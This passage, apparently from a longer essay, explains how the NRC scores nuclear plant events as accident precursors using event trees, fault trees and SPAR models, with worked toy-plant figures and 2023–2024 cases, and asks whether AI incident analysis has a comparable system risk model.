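# Why nuclear precursor analysis needs a system risk model, and whether AI has one

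## Core damage, event trees and the origin of precursor analysis

Accident sequence precursor analysis is a method for judging how close an operating event at a nuclear power plant came to a severe accident. The United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has run a programme of this kind since 1979. Plant operators must report certain failures and shutdowns to the agency. Analysts screen out most of the reports and, for the rest, calculate the probability that the event would go on to damage the reactor's fuel. An event whose probability passes a set threshold is a precursor. The NRC says the programme's aim is to identify, document and rank such events (*Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*).

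Regulators study precursors because severe accidents are too rare to learn from alone. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, count one core damage accident, Three Mile Island in 1979, in about 3,840 reactor-years of operation by American light-water reactors. Failed pump tests and tripped breakers are far more common. A regulator who can tell which of these minor events nearly became severe accidents gets evidence about accidents without waiting for them. People who develop or regulate artificial intelligence are in a somewhat similar position, with incidents to study and no catastrophe on record, and the nuclear method looks worth copying. Whether they can copy it depends on what goes into the calculation, which is mostly a model of the plant that engineers built beforehand.

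### Core damage and the layers in front of it

Splitting uranium atoms in a reactor's fuel produces heat, which water flowing past the fuel carries away. Inserting the control rods stops the splitting within seconds, but the radioactive fragments left in the fuel keep releasing heat as they decay, so the reactor needs cooling long after it has shut down. If cooling fails and is not restored, the water boils away and exposes the fuel rods, and their metal cladding heats up and oxidises until it no longer holds in the radioactive material.

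NRC's *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2013) defines core damage as damage that could lead to a release of radioactive material from the core large enough to affect public health. That is too vague for a calculation, so analysts have used more precise criteria, such as a cladding temperature of 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit (about 1,200 Celsius). NRC's 1990 study of five plants used water level instead. It counted the core of a pressurised-water reactor as damaged once the water fell to the top of the fuel with no prospect of prompt refilling, and the core of a boiling-water reactor as damaged once the water fell to two feet above the bottom of the fuel.

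Core damage comes before melting. At Three Mile Island, according to figures that Siu and colleagues cite, about 40 minutes passed between the first uncovering of the fuel and the first melting, and another 80 or so before fuel moved on a large scale. Some plant studies have treated core damage and melting as the same event, on the grounds that the gap is too short for anyone to intervene in the scenarios that matter. The exact marker used for core damage can still change a result when a model credits equipment that starts working late. Analysts may differ by hours or feet of water on where to set the marker, but they all understand its purpose.

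Core damage does not necessarily harm the public, since the reactor vessel and the containment building may still contain the radioactive material. Analysts call a model that stops at core damage a Level 1 model. A Level 2 model continues to the release of radioactive material from the plant, and a Level 3 model to its effects on people outside. Precursor analysis works at Level 1, so core damage is its end state, the outcome at which the model's accident sequences stop.

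Between normal operation and that end state, designers place several layers of protection, an approach they call defence in depth. The Commission has approved no formal definition of the phrase, and NRC's glossary lists several usages: the physical barriers of cladding, cooling system and containment; successive measures to prevent an accident and then to limit it; and duplicate equipment and different kinds of equipment for the same job. The common idea is that safety should never depend on one component. As a result, almost any single failure at a plant is harmless. Its importance depends on how many layers remained, which an observer cannot tell from the failed part alone.

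### Event trees and fault trees

Engineers use two kinds of diagram to count the remaining layers. Both start from the idea of an initiating event, a disturbance that requires the safety systems to act, such as a broken coolant pipe or a loss of grid power.

An event tree traces what can happen after an initiating event. It branches at each safety function, depending on whether the function succeeds or fails, and each path leads to an end state. NRC illustrates this with a parachute jump, in which the initiating event is leaving the aircraft. If the main chute opens, the jumper lands safely. If it does not, the tree branches again at the reserve chute, and only the path on which both chutes fail ends in a casualty.

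A fault tree works backwards from one of those failures, such as "the reserve chute fails", to everything that could cause it. The chute could tangle, or it could fail to deploy because a rip cord broke or an automatic release had a dead battery. Fault trees for a power plant include human errors and the failure of supporting systems as well as broken parts. Engineers break each failure down until they reach components for which they have failure data. A whole emergency cooling system may never have failed in service at a given plant, but pumps and valves of the same type have failed many times across the industry.

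The event tree sets out a sequence of questions (did emergency power start? did cooling continue?), and the fault trees supply the probability of a "no" at each fork. Software then lists the combinations of failures that are sufficient for core damage. A combination is a minimal cutset if removing any one failure would make it insufficient. In an NRC example, a plant loses grid power, then all its diesel generators, and also happens to have faulty electric cooling pumps. The pump faults are not part of the minimal cutset, because even working pumps could not have run without electricity. A model that treated the pumps as a separate layer of protection behind the diesels would overestimate the plant's protection.

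A success criterion is the minimum equipment or action that suffices for a safety function, and it determines what counts as failure in a fault tree. If the criterion is one pump out of three, the function survives two pump failures. A common-cause failure occurs when one shared cause disables several supposedly independent safeguards. For diesel generators, the possible causes NRC lists include bad fuel oil, a plugged radiator and faulty bearings. Two generators with separate engines and wiring may still use fuel from the same delivery, or come back from maintenance with the same mistake in both.

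### A toy plant

A small example shows how the pieces combine. A hypothetical plant has one initiating event, the loss of offsite power, which happens on average 0.03 times a year, or about once in 33 years. The plant has two backup diesel generators, either of which can run the cooling pumps. Each diesel fails independently with probability 0.05, and a shared cause disables both with probability 0.002. If both are out, operators and grid engineers try to restore power before the core overheats, and they fail to do so in time with probability 0.1.

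The event tree branches first on whether emergency power works and then, if it fails, on whether power returns in time. In the fault tree, emergency power fails if both diesels break down independently or if the shared cause disables them together. Calculating the core damage frequency takes four steps.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both diesels fail independently | 0.05 × 0.05 | 0.0025 |
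| Add the shared cause | 0.0025 + 0.002 | 0.0045 |
| Multiply by the yearly rate of offsite power losses | 0.03 × 0.0045 | 1.35 × 10⁻⁴ a year |
| Multiply by the chance that power does not return in time | 1.35 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.1 | 1.35 × 10⁻⁵ a year |

The addition in the second line double-counts the rare case in which the diesels suffer both kinds of failure at once. Correcting for this would change 0.0045 to 0.004495, so analysts often skip the correction when the probabilities are small.

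The other two end states are safe. In nearly all cases, 0.03 × 0.9955 a year, at least one diesel runs and nothing further happens. About 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ times a year, no diesel runs but power returns in time to prevent core damage. These two frequencies and the core damage frequency of 1.35 × 10⁻⁵ add up to the original 0.03, because every loss of offsite power ends in one of the three states.

A frequency of 1.35 × 10⁻⁵ a year corresponds to an average of one core damage event in about 74,000 years. No plant will run for that long, and Siu and colleagues call such an interval a theoretical concept. They see the practical value of the frequency in calculating the chance of an event over a given period and in combining it with other events. They reviewed recent estimates for 61 American reactor units and found a range from about 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 1 × 10⁻⁴ a year, with a median near 5 × 10⁻⁵. The toy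 plant falls inside this range only because of the numbers chosen for it. A real plant has dozens of initiating events, diesels that start and then stop, equipment out of service for maintenance, and some steam-driven pumps that can run for a while without the diesels, so its core damage frequency is the sum over a very large number of sequences.

Even so, the toy plant resembles a real one in how much a shared cause contributes to its risk. The independent failures contribute 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ a year and the shared cause 6 × 10⁻⁶, so the shared cause accounts for 44 per cent of the risk, although it is 25 times less likely than the failure of a single diesel. If the owner added a third diesel and all failures were independent, core damage from this source would become twenty times rarer. With a shared cause that still disables all the diesels at once, the frequency would drop only to about 6.4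 × 10⁻⁶, roughly half of what it was. An analyst who left common-cause failure out of the fault tree would underestimate the original risk by almost a factor of two and overestimate the benefit of the third diesel by about a factor of ten.

### Where the success criteria come from

In a real model, the rate of offsite power losses and the failure probability of a diesel are estimated by counting, because utilities lose grid power and test diesels often enough to produce useful statistics. The toy plant's rule that one diesel out of two is enough is instead a claim about physics, that the pumps one diesel can drive will move enough water to keep the fuel covered and cool.

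Engineers establish it by calculation. They model how much heat the core gives off at each moment after shutdown, how pressure and water level respond, and how hot the cladding gets with one pump running, with two, or with none. Siu and colleagues list this discipline, thermal hydraulics, among the inputs to a plant risk model, and say its role is to determine what equipment performance is necessary to avoid fuel damage. The same calculations determine what "in time" means in the last line of the table. The 0.1 there is the chance that restoring power takes longer than the core can last, and how long it can last depends on how quickly its water boils away.

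The result is very sensitive to this part of the model. If the heat transfer calculations had shown that the plant needs both diesels, the independent failure probability for emergency power would be the chance that at least one diesel fails, 1 − 0.95², or 0.0975. Adding the shared cause gives 0.0995, and multiplying by 0.03 and 0.1 gives about 3 × 10⁻⁴ core damage events a year. That is 22 times the baseline, with the same grid, diesels and failure records.

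### From the Reactor Safety Study to a standing programme

Plant risk models of this kind date from the 1970s. Before then, regulators relied mainly on design-basis accidents, a chosen set of severe but credible accidents that every plant had to withstand. In 1967 F. R. Farmer proposed considering a whole spectrum of accidents and their probabilities instead, which removed the need to class each accident as credible or incredible. The NRC's Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) applied this idea in 1975 and was the first comprehensive probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear plants, as such studies are called.

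Some of the study's results contradicted the engineering opinion of the day. Siu and colleagues single out the finding that a small pipe break could contribute more to risk than the large break designers had prepared for. The study's analysts also drew attention to human error, common-cause failures, and systems that the rules did not class as safety equipment.

In 1978 a review group under Harold Lewis reported to the NRC on the study. The group criticized the numbers but wanted more work in the same style, and wanted it to draw on events at operating plants. It wrote that significant sequences and precursors should "be subjected to the kind of analysis contained in WASH-1400". According to Coyne (2024), in *An Overview of Current Risk-Informed Decision-Making Research Activities*, one stated motive was doubt about whether the 1975 study had included all the accident sequences it should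 have. Analyzing real events was a way to find any sequences the study had missed.

The accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, followed in 1979 and combined a small loss of coolant with human error. A relief valve stuck open, coolant escaped, and operators who misread their instruments cut back the emergency cooling. The Rogovin report, produced by a special inquiry, concluded that the industry and the regulator had to evaluate operating experience systematically and across all plants.

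The NRC's accounts of how the Accident Sequence Precursor programme began differ slightly. *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor Program* (2007) dates it to 1979 and names only the Lewis review as its cause. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes it as a response to both the Lewis and the Rogovin reports. The dates favour the 2007 account, because the Rogovin report came out in January 1980. Either way, Three Mile Island surely helped the programme survive. The accident is not on the programme's list of significant precursors, because core damage actually occurred.

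At first the programme belonged to an NRC office for analysing operational data. In 1998 the Commission approved its move to the agency's research office, on the condition that the work stay independent of licensing. The programme's stated purposes have included ranking events and, according to the NRC's 2007 paper, providing "a partial check" on the accident scenarios that plant risk models predict. Analysts use the model to judge how serious an event was, and an event that does not fit shows them where the model is incomplete.

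### The SPAR models

The programme now uses Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) models. They developed from two sets of simplified event trees that analysts used for precursor work in the early 1980s, and each is now a full set of linked event trees and fault trees for a particular plant. NRC explains that each model traces combinations of system and operator successes and failures to either a safe state or the onset of core damage, and that the frequencies of the core damage sequences add up to the plant's total core damage frequency. The toy plant's table does the same for one initiating event.

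Coyne counted 67 of these models in October 2024, covering every operating plant in the country. All of them include high winds and earthquakes as well as failures inside the plant, and 23 also include fire. The NRC owns the models, and the companies that run the plants keep their own, which are usually more detailed. The agency's versions follow common conventions and use industry-average failure data, so an analyst can move from one plant to another without learning a new model each time, but they lose some local detail. NRC staff compare the SPAR results with those of the companies' models where they can, and try to explain the differences, to see how the averaging affects the results.

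When an event warrants close study, the analyst alters the plant's SPAR model to match what happened, marking whatever failed as failed and whatever was out for repair as unavailable. The event's score is the probability of core damage calculated with the altered model. If the event does not fit the model at all, NRC's procedure calls for changing the model before going on.

### What a score depends on

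Suppose the operators of the toy plant discover during a monthly test that one diesel will not start. The log entry doesn't show how close the plant was to core damage while that diesel was unavailable. To estimate that, an analyst has to know how often the grid fails, whether one diesel is enough, how likely the second diesel is to have the same fault, and how quickly power usually comes back. At a plant that needed both diesels, the same entry would mean that emergency power had been lost entirely.

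A precursor's score therefore has meaning only relative to the model that produced it. Without the event trees, fault trees and success criteria, an analyst has only a description of what broke and someone's impression of how serious it was.

The claim supports an argument about AI that has three premises. Scoring an event as a precursor requires a system risk model, in which engineers specify in advance which combinations of failures lead to the accident of concern and how likely each one is. Nuclear plants have such a model, and its makers have validated it, meaning they have evidence that its structure and numbers match the plant. AI has no such model. If these premises are right, nobody can currently score an AI incident the way the NRC scores a failed diesel, and any probability attached to one would be a personal judgement presented as a measurement.

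Each of the premises can be challenged. People in other industries rank near misses, and some may do so usefully without anything like an event tree. "Validated" is a strong word for a nuclear risk model because, as Siu and colleagues acknowledge, the accidents it describes are too rare for anyone to check it against accident statistics. There are also candidates for the missing AI model. Some researchers write threat models, which trace a causal path from an AI system and an actor or a behaviour to a harm. Others run capability evaluations, which test what an AI model can do. A scientific theory of how capabilities arise might one day supply the success criteria. A candidate need not equal a SPAR model to be useful, since early precursor analysts began scoring events with only simplified event trees.

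## How an operating event is scored as a precursor

Every year NRC staff narrow all the event reports filed by plant operators to a handful of precursors in three stages: a quick screen, a review by an analyst and, if an event still looks serious, a detailed calculation with the plant's SPAR model. The plant model matters least in the first stage, when reviewers rely on a checklist and their own experience, and most in the last.

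### From event report to shortlist

The reports that companies must file are called licensee event reports. Idaho National Laboratory, a contractor to the agency, reads 100 to 200 of these a year and compares each with criteria that the NRC first drew up in 1988 and has revised since. An event goes forward if it meets any one of them. Three are concrete:

- an unplanned reactor shutdown (a "trip") with a complication, such as two control rods failing to insert;
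- a trip that involves a disturbance known to threaten the core, such as a loss of offsite power, a loss of coolant or a ruptured steam generator tube;
- the loss of one or more trains of a listed safety system, a train being one of several duplicate sets of equipment.

The laboratory also forwards any event that the company has scored at 10⁻⁶ or more, and any event that a reviewer believes, from experience, could have led to core damage. This screening removes about 85 per cent of the reports.

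Some events are never screened. The laboratory does not read security-related reports and the programme does not score them, so the scores cover accidents but not attacks on a plant. Companies also generally do not report the failure of one train in a system that has several. Analysts find some of these failures by reading inspection reports and talking to the agency's regional risk specialists. The NRC's annual report for 2023 listed five precursors, and for four of them the company had issued no event report.

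An agency analyst then reviews each event on the shortlist, and many need no detailed calculation. The analyst can drop an event if the equipment was degraded but could still have done its job, or if it was out of action for less time than the plant's operating rules allow. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) gives the reasons for dropping each event that year. At Dresden 2, technicians found an air pocket in the discharge pipe of an emergency cooling system. The analyst dropped the event after a contractor determined that the system would still have run for the required 24 hours. At Calvert Cliffs 1, a fault disabled one diesel generator for nine days, within the 14-day limit. The analyst ran the plant model anyway and estimated the risk from the outage at 10⁻⁷.

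In many cases other NRC staff have already estimated the risk. When inspectors find that a company's error has degraded safety equipment, the agency rates the finding by colour in a separate procedure, the Significance Determination Process. Green means an increase in core damage probability below 10⁻⁶, white means 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵, yellow means 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴, and red means anything higher. Since 2006 precursor analysts have adopted the colour as their own result where they can. They must do their own analysis if the reactor tripped, if the inspectors found no error by the company, or if several pieces of equipment were out of action at once for unrelated reasons, because the inspection process evaluates one error at a time. Precursor analysis covers everything that was wrong with the plant during the event, whoever was to blame, including equipment out for routine maintenance.

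### The two measures and their thresholds

Sometimes a disturbance actually occurs, such as a loss of offsite power. The analyst then takes the disturbance as given and calculates the conditional core damage probability, or CCDP:

CCDP = P(core damage | the initiating event and the observed failures)

The vertical bar means "given". At other times nothing disturbs the plant, but someone discovers that a piece of safety equipment has not been working. The analyst then calculates the increase in core damage probability, or ΔCDP, over the time T for which the equipment was out of action:

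ΔCDP = P(core damage during T | the observed failures) − P(core damage during T | the plant in its normal state)

Because both probabilities are small, yearly frequencies give a close approximation, ΔCDP ≈ (F₁ − F₀) × T, where F₁ is the core damage frequency with the equipment failed, F₀ is the plant's ordinary frequency, and T is in years. In an older NRC analysis of a diesel failure at the Sequoyah plant in 1983, the ordinary core damage probability over the period was 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ and the probability with the diesel failed was 3.3 × 10⁻⁵, an increase of about 3.1 × 10⁻⁵.

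NRC analysts call T the exposure time. It covers the whole period in which the equipment could not have done its job, including the time before anyone noticed, so it is often much longer than the repair takes. If a reactor trips while equipment is degraded, analysts calculate both measures and report the higher one.

| Label | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Precursor, degraded equipment with no initiating event | ΔCDP of at least 10⁻⁶ |
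| Precursor, initiating event | CCDP above 10⁻⁶ or above a plant-specific value, whichever is greater |
| Important precursor | Either measure at 10⁻⁴ or more |
| Significant precursor | Either measure at 10⁻³ or more |

Analysts subtract nothing from a CCDP, so even a trip in which every system works scores above zero, because the systems might have failed. To keep routine trips out of the results, the NRC compares each initiating event with a reference case at the same plant. In the reference case, the reactor permanently loses its feedwater and condenser, which normally carry away its heat, but all the safety equipment is in working order. If the reference case has a CCDP above 10⁻⁶, that CCDP becomes the plant's threshold.

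The NRC reports significant precursors to Congress. Its *Report to Congress on Abnormal Occurrences* for fiscal year 2025 contains no event at a commercial nuclear power plant.

### Putting the event into the plant model

In a SPAR model, a diesel generator's failure is a "basic event", an entry at the bottom of a fault tree. If the diesel failed during the operating event, the analyst sets that entry to TRUE, which amounts to a probability of 1. If the other diesel started and ran, the analyst still leaves its failure probability at the usual value.

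The analyst treats the failures in an event as certain but leaves the successes to chance, because the score would be useless otherwise. Every event that the programme scores ended without core damage, so at least one safeguard must have worked each time. If the analyst treated the successes as certain too, every event would score zero. If the analyst left the failures at their ordinary probabilities, every loss of offsite power at a given plant would get the same score, whatever else had failed. With only the failures treated as certain, the score estimates how often the remaining safeguards would fail if the plant got into this state many times.

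A CCDP does not count a diesel's successful start during the event as evidence that it was in working order. This makes the CCDP a poor guide to how near the plant came to core damage that day, but a better guide to how much protection the plant had left, which a regulator needs to know before the next event.

Analysts also need a rule for which further failures to postulate. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* gives the example of a burned-out light bulb in a plant's office building, which would count as an accident precursor if analysts could pair any event with a postulated rupture of the reactor vessel. In the plant model, no fault tree contains the bulb and a vessel rupture is equally likely whether or not the bulb works, so the two terms of the ΔCDP cancel and the score is zero.

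Once the failures are in the model, the analyst calculates a first estimate that gives the crew no credit for fixing anything. Only then does the analyst ask whether the operators could have restored the lost function by other means, or repaired the failed part in time. The NRC sets conditions for this recovery credit. Suppose a plant trips with one train of auxiliary feedwater out of service, and the company points out that a standby pump could have done the same job. Analysts will include the pump if the company can show that:

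- its documents describe the system, with a clear diagram;
- a written procedure for using it existed at the time;
- the operators had trained on it;
- earlier analyses show that there would have been enough time;
- its use would not have hindered other recovery work.

Equipment that the company installed after the event does not count in the score. Without rules like this, a company could lower almost any score by claiming that its staff would have thought of a way to respond.

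Analysts treat recovery as probabilistic, like other successes, even when the crew did recover the plant. In February 1996 a storm cut offsite power to Catawba 2 while one diesel generator was out for maintenance. The other generator started, but its output breaker would not close, and operators took 2 hours and 25 minutes to close it. The event scored 2 × 10⁻³, which made it a significant precursor.

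A second analyst and the branch chief check every evaluation, including those that fall below the threshold. The analysis of a precursor also goes to division management and then to the company, which has 30 days to comment. Companies have access to the SPAR model of their own plant and can rerun the calculation. Until 2024 the agency sent companies only the analyses of events that scored 10⁻⁴ or more.

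### Scores for the toy plant

The scores below use the toy plant's earlier probabilities, 0.0045 that both diesels fail and 0.1 that power returns too late. The plant has no feedwater or condenser to supply a reference case, so its threshold is 10⁻⁶ for every kind of event.

| What happened | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Offsite power lost, both diesels run | 0.0045 × 0.1 | CCDP 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
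| Offsite power lost, one diesel fails from a cause confined to it | 0.05 × 0.1 | CCDP 5 × 10⁻³ |
| The same, but a shared cause cannot be ruled out | (0.0045 ÷ 0.052) × 0.1 | CCDP 8.7 × 10⁻³ |
| One diesel out of action for 90 days, no loss of offsite power | (1.5 × 10⁻⁴ − 1.35 × 10⁻⁵) × 90/365 | ΔCDP 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ |

In the first row, only the grid failed, but the event is still an important precursor. Its score is the ordinary chance that both diesels would have failed, multiplied by the chance that power would have come back too late. Real plants score lower because they have more ways to cool the reactor. When South Texas 1 lost offsite power in July 2024 and its diesels and auxiliary feedwater pumps started, the score was 4 × 10⁻⁶, about a hundred times lower than in the first row.

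Whether the analyst gets 5 × 10⁻³ or 8.7 × 10⁻³ depends on what is known about the cause of the failure. If a mechanic has found a broken part that could not affect the other engine, only the second diesel's own 0.05 chance of failure remains. If nobody knows yet why the diesel failed, the shared cause is still possible. A diesel fails, from its own fault or the shared cause, with probability 0.05 + 0.002, or 0.052, and both fail with probability 0.0045. Given that one has failed, the chance that the other is out too is 0.0045 ÷ 0.052, or about 0.087. The shared cause is rare, but it accounts for about 4 per cent of a given diesel's failures and always disables the second diesel too.

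For the 90-day outage, the analyst compares two yearly frequencies of core damage. With one diesel out of service, core damage requires a loss of offsite power, a failure of the remaining diesel and slow restoration of power, which gives 0.03 × 0.05 × 0.1, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ a year. The ordinary frequency is 1.35 × 10⁻⁵ a year. Over 90 days, the difference is 3.4 × 10⁻⁵. The same broken diesel scored about 150 times higher in the second row because the grid had already failed there, while the chance of losing the grid in any given 90 days is less than 1 per cent. At this plant, the score passes the precursor threshold of 10⁻⁶ after less than three days.

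Now suppose that mechanics had taken the second diesel apart for maintenance during five of the 90 days. For those five days the toy plant had no emergency power, and its core damage frequency was 0.03 × 0.1, or 3 × 10⁻³ a year. Adding the scores for the 85 days and the five days gives 7.3 × 10⁻⁵, more than double the original figure, with over half coming from the five days. An analyst who scored each diesel's outage as if the other had been available, and added the results, would get only 3.6 × 10⁻⁵. NRC staff call such overlaps windowed events, and look for them in other reports from the same plant, going back a year at most.

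### A fire and a failed test

Two recent cases show how little a score depends on how alarming the event was.

On 21 March 2024 a main transformer at the Waterford plant in Louisiana failed and caught fire, and the reactor tripped automatically. The fire badly damaged a second transformer, which should have taken over the supply to half of the plant's equipment, so a diesel generator had to power one of the safety-related electrical buses. The feedwater regulating valves switched to manual control and let too much water through. This cooled the reactor and lowered its pressure enough to trigger the emergency injection signal, but the pressure recovered before any water went in. The plant's fire brigade put out the fire in 41 minutes.

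The analyst modelled the Waterford fire as a reactor trip with a partial loss of offsite power and, as Hunter reports, got a mean CCDP of 6 × 10⁻⁶. That is below the 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ for Waterford's reference case, an unrecoverable loss of feedwater and condenser, so the fire was not a precursor. The loss of power at South Texas 1 was a precursor despite its lower CCDP of 4 × 10⁻⁶, because the agency measures each trip against a reference case at its own plant. This rule is a policy decision about which events deserve attention. The CCDPs, rather than the precursor labels, show which plant had less protection left.

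No accident was under way at Sequoyah, in Tennessee, on 19 September 2023. Operators were running diesel 1B in a scheduled 24-hour test and shut it down when alarms sounded after about four and a half hours. An exhaust valve had fallen into one of the cylinders and damaged its wall. Mechanics had the engine working again ten days later. Hunter (2025), in *Failure of Emergency Diesel Generator '1B' During Testing*, scored the failure as a precursor for both reactors on the site, with mean ΔCDPs of 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ for Unit 1 and 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ for Unit 2, which the programme rounds to 10⁻⁵ and 5 × 10⁻⁶.

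Most of the work in that analysis went into three questions. One was how long the diesel had been unable to do its job. It had passed every monthly test that year, but those tests usually lasted two hours, and the plant model requires a diesel to run for 24. Counting running time backwards from the failure, Hunter reached 24 hours on 25 January and inferred that the diesel would have failed before completing a 24-hour run on any demand after that date. The exposure time, from then until the repair, was 246 days. This assumes that the part wore out in proportion to running time, which nobody can confirm. But the conclusion does not depend heavily on that assumption, because the score would drop below the threshold only if the exposure had been shorter than 30 days for Unit 1 or 60 days for Unit 2.

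Hunter also had to decide how likely the plant's other diesels were to share the fault. The standard model treated diesels at the two reactors as more closely linked than the records suggested. Of 372 common-cause failures in the agency's database for 1989 to 2021, an initial review found only ten that affected similar equipment in different units at about the same time. Hunter cut the probability of a failure shared between the units to a tenth and called the change a judgement. As a test, Hunter also removed the shared failure between units altogether, which lowered the result by only 6 per cent.

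The model also accounts for what the crew could have done, including using the portable emergency equipment that the plant keeps for a long blackout. Hunter allowed for repair of a diesel generator only in the first hour, reasoning that operators would then turn to the portable equipment and that disconnecting electrical loads to save the batteries might make it impossible to restart a diesel.

The calculation spread the risk over many accident sequences. The largest contributor for Unit 1 accounts for only about 10 per cent of the total. In that sequence, a storm cuts offsite power, emergency power fails, and the pump seals leak. In the second largest, emergency power works, but the auxiliary feedwater and the backup method of cooling both fail. An engineer asked to imagine the consequences of a broken diesel might well have missed this second sequence, because emergency power works in it.

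The scores are uncertain. For Unit 2, the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile is 7.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, which includes the threshold. Earlier estimates of the same failure also differed. A preliminary NRC evaluation put the increase in core damage frequency at 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ a year for Unit 1 and 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ for Unit 2, while the company's evaluation put Unit 2 in the 10⁻⁷ range, at least 20 times lower. By the company's figure, Unit 2 would have had no precursor. Parties using the same method can still reach different answers, but they can trace their disagreement to particular assumptions, such as the exposure time or the link between diesels, and test how much each one matters.

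### The programme's results

Companies issued 165 event reports in 2024, according to Hunter's annual report. The initial screen removed 141. Analysts examined the other 24 and found nine precursors, two of them from one report on a diesel that served both reactors at Susquehanna. A tenth came from an inspection at Waterford, which had issued no report. A diesel there failed a 24-hour test in October 2024, seven months after the fire. Hunter listed the failure as a preliminary precursor with an exposure time of 94 days. Six of the year's ten precursors involved a fault in an emergency diesel or its ventilation.

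There were 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began. Only two were important precursors, both losses of offsite power, and they account for about 65 per cent of the summed risk. On average, each carried about 67 times as much risk as each of the other 72. The number of precursors in a decade can therefore be a poor guide to their summed risk.

Hunter found no statistically significant trend in the number of precursors over those ten years (p = 0.6), and read this as a sign that the companies' risk management works. The evidence for that is thin, because with about seven precursors a year the test could easily miss a moderate change in either direction. The choice of years also matters, since the NRC had found a clear decline for 2013 to 2022 (p = 0.0009), a window that starts only two years earlier. Hunter also notes that the 16 diesel precursors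 of the latest three years equal the highest three-year total in the programme's history. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* more cautiously treats precursor data as one of several inputs to a judgement about safety. The NRC released its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* in June 2026.

Scores of 10⁻³ and above have become very rare. The NRC's list of them, which goes back to events in 1969, has four entries since 1990 and none after 2002. The highest score, 0.4, is for the 1975 Browns Ferry fire. It started when an engineer used a candle to look for air leaks, and it disabled all of Unit 1's emergency core cooling systems. The list also includes a September 1977 event at Davis-Besse, scored at 10⁻³, in which a relief valve on the reactor's cooling system opened nine times and then stuck open. The same kind of valve stuck open at Three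 Mile Island eighteen months later.

### The jobs the plant model does

The plant model serves five functions in this scoring. Another field that wanted to score its incidents the same way would need a substitute for each.

1. It fixes the end state. Every score is a probability of core damage, so analysts can decide whether an event belongs in the programme at all. In 2024 inspectors issued a white finding over security at the Millstone plant, which on the colour scale ranks with most of that year's precursors. Hunter left it out because it did not raise the risk of core damage.

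2. It guides the screening. The criteria of the 1970s and 1980s usually discarded a failure of safety equipment if a duplicate was still available. Later calculations showed that such a failure can exceed 10⁻⁶ without any help from a second one, and the NRC now thinks its precursor counts for those decades are probably too low. A checklist with no model behind it would have had no such correction.

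3. It weighs one event against another. A transformer fire and a worn spring in a diesel have no natural unit in common, and the number of alarms or the length of the outage would be a misleading substitute. At Watts Bar 2 in May 2024 an operator closed the wrong valve while the other train was out for maintenance, and the plant lost its residual heat removal function completely. It lasted four minutes, and inspectors rated the error green.

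4. It combines failures that overlap. The Davis-Besse analysis of 2002 included cracked nozzles and damage to the head of the reactor vessel, an emergency sump that debris could have clogged, and pumps that might not have worked when needed, all discovered on different dates. Together they scored 6 × 10⁻³. The model also guards against counting the same thing twice. SPAR models already include a chance of about 1.5 per cent that a diesel is out for maintenance, or some 32 hours in three months. If the second diesel was actually out for 15 hours while the first was broken, the analyst can leave the model as it is. If it was out for seven days of a 15-day exposure, the analyst has to model the overlap explicitly.

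5. It allows analysts to add scores up and follow them over time. The programme publishes an index of the total risk from precursors, averaged over the country's plants, which spreads the risk of a long-lasting fault over its full duration. The comparison over decades is rougher, because the NRC used simpler calculations until 1992 and these may have overstated some events. For 2015 to 2024 the index, like the precursor count, shows no significant trend (p = 0.7).

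## In what sense a plant risk model is validated

The NRC and the company that runs Sequoyah both estimated the risk from one broken diesel generator. Their estimates differed by a factor of at least 20, and no accident record could show which was closer. The same difficulty applies to any claim that engineers have validated a plant risk model, because the evidence for the model's parts is much better than the evidence for the total risk it calculates.

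To validate a plant risk model, engineers can draw on calculations and experiments that support the success criteria, records of component failures, reviews by outside experts and plant companies, and operating events that expose mistakes in the model. They have almost no data for comparing predicted accident rates with the accidents that happened.

### Success criteria and failure data

A wrong success criterion can make a whole model's results wrong. The toy plant's core damage frequency rose 22-fold when the criterion required both diesels instead of one. NRC staff check the criteria in their SPAR models with MELCOR, a code that simulates how a reactor heats up and loses water during an accident. According to NRC's 2015 *Status of the Standardized Plant Analysis Risk Models*, some of these calculations confirmed the existing criteria and others supported changes. The staff studied the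 Byron plant in Illinois in detail and planned to apply the results to a group of similar Westinghouse reactors, allowing for differences in design and operation.

MELCOR is also a model, so engineers have to check codes like it against experiments. At the Loss-of-Fluid Test facility in Idaho, researchers deliberately let coolant escape from a small working reactor and measured what happened. Applying such measurements to a reactor many times larger takes more calculation, but an experiment could still contradict a success criterion.

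Failure data were scarce at first. In NRC's *Discussion of ORNL Report, "Potential Precursors to Severe Core Damage"* (1982), the transcript of a briefing to the commissioners, staff member Robert Bernero recalled that the 1975 Reactor Safety Study had borrowed pipe failure rates from oil refineries. By 1982 American reactors had run for 400 to 500 reactor-years, and the records showed small breaks in the cooling system about ten times as often as the study had assumed. Analysts had already raised the rate in their newer models.

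The first report of the precursor programme, Minarick and Kukielka's *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (1982), provided a broader check. It estimated failure probabilities from events between 1969 and 1979, and many were within a factor of ten of the 1975 study's median values. This is a loose standard, because if the toy plant lost offsite power ten times as often as its owner believed, its core damage frequency would also be ten times as high as believed.

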